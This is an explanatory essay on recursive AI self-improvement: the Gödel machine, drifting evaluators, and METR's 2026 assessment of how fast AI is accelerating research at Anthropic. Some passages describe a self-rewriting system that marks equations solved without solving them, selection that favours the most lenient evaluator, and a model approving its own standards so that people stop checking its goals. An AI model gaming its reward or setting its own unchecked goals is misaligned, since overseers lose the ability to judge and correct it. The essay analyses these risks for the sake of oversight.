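The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, could rewrite all of its code without losing its standard. It starts with a program, a utility function, and axioms that describe its hardware, its environment and the program itself. Its utility at time t is the total reward it expects over the rest of its life,

u(t) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. The machine works as follows:

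1. One part of the program deals with ordinary tasks while another searches for proofs.
2. The search considers a rewrite, which may alter any part of the program, including the search.
3. It looks for a proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher utility than continuing to search.
4. If it finds one, the machine rewrites itself and carries on from the new program.

Continuing to search could lead to a better rewrite later, so the proof in step 3 also has to establish that waiting isn't worthwhile.

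The machine can rewrite its utility function, but it has to prove that the change is worthwhile under the current one. Suppose the current function counts solved equations, and the machine considers a new function that gives the maximum score for doing nothing. A successor with the new function would solve no equations, so the change would lower the score under the current function, and the machine rejects it. The same rule preserves any flaw in the utility function. If the function counts equations marked as solved, and the machine can prove that marking them is quicker than solving them, it will switch to marking them.

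Few changes to a real AI system allow such a proof. No set of axioms determines what people will ask a language model next month, so nobody can prove that a new training method will make its answers better. Even with complete axioms, finding the proof can take more computation than the rewrite saves. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some improvements may have no proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark tests instead, so it can accept improvements that nobody can prove, but it can also accept changes that raise the score without improving the system.

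### Evaluators that change with the system

A fixed test eventually stops separating good agents from better ones, so some 2026 proposals revise the evaluator along with the agents. Chen and colleagues count 318 papers on designing or improving evaluators, 82% of them from 2026. These evaluators include language models used as judges, reward models that score each step of an argument, and lists of grading criteria.

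The revised evaluator needs an improvement signal too. If a system keeps whichever evaluator gives its agents the highest marks, the most lenient one wins. Requiring each evaluator to resemble its predecessor prevents sudden changes but allows gradual ones. Suppose each revision reverses a random 5% of the previous version's pass-or-fail verdicts. After n revisions, the expected agreement with the original is

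(1 + 0.9^n) / 2,

which is 67% after ten revisions and 56% after twenty. Two evaluators that tossed coins would agree 50% of the time.

A fixed set of cases with known verdicts can stop this drift, just as the frozen ancestor gave researchers a constant reference for evolving bacteria. The set has to be large, because with 400 cases, the measured accuracy of an evaluator that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which makes a real improvement of one point easy to miss in the sampling noise. The set also contains only cases that somebody could already judge, but a research system needs its evaluator most for results that nobody has seen before.

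A laboratory can also score an evaluator of research ideas by whether the ideas work when somebody later tries them. But if the evaluator rejects 80 of 100 ideas and the laboratory tries only the other 20, it will find the bad ideas that the evaluator accepted but none of the good ones that it rejected. Trying a few randomly chosen rejected ideas would reveal some of those mistakes, though most of those experiments will fail.

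### Judging an idea and choosing a question

Chen and colleagues divide setting research directions into two problems. The first is choosing what deserves evaluation, and the second is verification, or establishing whether an idea or result is sound. Their ranking of signals, from proof checkers down to a model's confidence, applies only to verification. A perfect judge could reject every unsound proposal on a list without being able to tell that the list omitted the most important question.

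Current models are unreliable even at the first problem. SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 research proposals, found that the twelve models it covered tended to judge proposals too favourably. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 proposals are sound, and a model approves 18 of those and 48 of the 80 unsound ones. Only 27% of the approved proposals would be sound. If the model approved the same 18 but only eight unsound ones, the figure would be 69%.

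The harm from a biased judgement depends on how a laboratory uses it. A bias that shifts every score equally would still leave the best ten proposals at the top of the list. But the laboratory also has to decide whether even those ten are worth testing, and for that the scores themselves must be accurate.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected the finished research in both cases. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly, so the failure was not limited to one company's model. Two case studies can't establish a failure rate, and researchers who have already answered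 a question may prefer their own approach. Still, their verdicts tested whether the work answered the question well enough to count as research, which running the code could not do.

The automated alignment researchers that Anthropic reported in August 2026 worked on failures that already had a score, which made their results easier to judge. With a score, an agent can try many repairs and keep the ones that help without asking a person about each. But by then someone has already noticed the failure, decided that it matters and worked out how to measure it. Success on such tasks is therefore compatible with the rejections that Kirgis and colleagues report.

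### How Anthropic measures its own acceleration

A company that wants to know whether AI is speeding up its research has to evaluate the loop itself. Anthropic has published several measures, and they give very different impressions.

An index from September 2026 estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude leads. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, though "leading" still meant working under human supervision. Anthropic's models made the ratings, so they could favour Claude's contributions through self-preference bias. This bias would exaggerate the upward trend if it grew with newer models, but not if it stayed constant.

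In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the assumed curve. Claude's share of the work rose from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 50% in February 2027, but if the odds (the share Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't) keep growing at a constant percentage rate, it reaches 50% in October 2026. This share also doesn't measure the speed of research, since Claude could lead half of all projects without finishing them any sooner than people did.

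Staff can directly estimate how much AI speeds up research, but they may judge this badly. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected that the report overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it.

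It can also be unclear what a productivity estimate means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one strict reading of a reported fourfold gain, in which Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

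Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that it still implies a large gain. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, a researcher's output more than doubles in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

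A simple model shows how much those assumptions matter. It takes research output to be proportional to C^a × H^(1−a), where C is the amount of code, H is all other work, and a is the importance of code. If a is one third and H stays fixed, eight times as much code doubles the output. If half of that code adds nothing, the amount of useful code rises only fourfold and output rises by 59%.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

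METR gained much closer access later in the year and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

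The main calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores grew before and after October 2025. The data included three recent models that Anthropic had not released. They finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR placed unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees could first use them.

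METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or scale. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

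The scale matters because the index has no natural unit. Doubling every score would double both growth rates and leave their ratio unchanged, but stretching only the upper part of the scale would change it. If a model gains ten points in each of two years, but the second ten represent twice as large an advance as the first, progress has doubled.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. According to METR, this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

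METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the staff on the project concluded that, for clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were now getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted.

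Even if METR's figures are right, AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.7 rather than doubling it. If the company moves at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would move at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

| Measure | Reported result | What supplies the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | About 12 times as productive | Employees' impressions of their own work |
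| Code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as many lines | A count of lines |
| Work that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | Ratings by Anthropic's models |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Tasks with checkable answers |

METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very weak evidence. Someone who works twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and quick experiments may yield nothing useful. The benchmark trend comes closest to measuring the loop's output, but only for tasks with clear answers. METR warns that the focus on such tasks and an unusually slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 may both exaggerate the acceleration. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has at times understated the practical effect of new models.

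METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within twelve months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project. AI still worked mainly as an assistant. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

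### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. It acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence allows several interpretations and that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

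McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That reason is plausible, but it means evidence strong enough to persuade outsiders may be too sensitive to publish. Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions, so the verdict is external, but other researchers can repeat only a small part of the analysis.

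Access has already changed what the public knows. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at below a factor of two. It said it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was only slightly below two and that Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

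The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace. According to thezvi, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to its data on newer, unreleased models. All these estimates fall within METR's interval, so they don't prove that the pace rose from September to November.

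### A threshold that depends on the forecast

The exact figures matter because Anthropic's safety policy ties precautions to the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of progress. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold.

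Anthropic has since changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold and calls the assessment uncertain. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, Anthropic says it has determined that the company meets the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. A forecast gives earlier warning than a measurement but relies more on the company's own judgement.

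Anthropic has also added a pause to the loop. Newly trained models that advance the frontier may not work on future models for 14 days, except on safety, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US Congress to require a pause of 60 to 90 days. METR's review of the whole company took 78 days, so 14 days would leave outsiders little time for a comparable review. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker objects that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator that nobody else checks, which moves the problem of who checks the judge from the company to the government.

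### Outcomes and the choice of questions

Outside checks on results might be enough to keep the loop improving. On this view, a laboratory doesn't need a separate measure of good questions. A research agent that picks poor questions will find few changes that improve its successor, so selection on the successor's performance will favour agents that choose better. Natural selection produced complex organisms without anyone choosing a direction, and AIDE² chose which rewrites to try, with private scores used to select among them. Faster experiments also reduce the time lost to poor choices. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more.

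Such learning is difficult because it needs many results. Suppose one way of choosing questions leads to a useful discovery in 10% of projects and another in 15%. A conventional statistical test needs about 680 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Agents can run that many small experiments, but no company can train hundreds of frontier models to compare research strategies. Small experiments can replace large ones only where their results also hold at larger scale.

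The opposing view is that people contribute something no score can replace when they choose what to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark the answers. Data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work show AI completing much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends predict, and he finds the gap is growing. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so he doesn't refute METR's estimate. But nothing in a loop that selected only on the benchmarks would have prompted a search for the gap.

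In another example, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called such a delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An index of capabilities would reflect only the lost time, so somebody had to decide that security was worth the delay.

The two views partly concern different choices. A model can learn from results to predict which experiment will raise a given score, and it may become better at this than people. Results can't settle which score to raise, because calling a result good already assumes a standard. A model can propose a new standard, and people can compare it with what they care about before adopting it. If the model also approves the standard, people no longer make that comparison, and a rising score shows only that the system is meeting a goal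 it set for itself.
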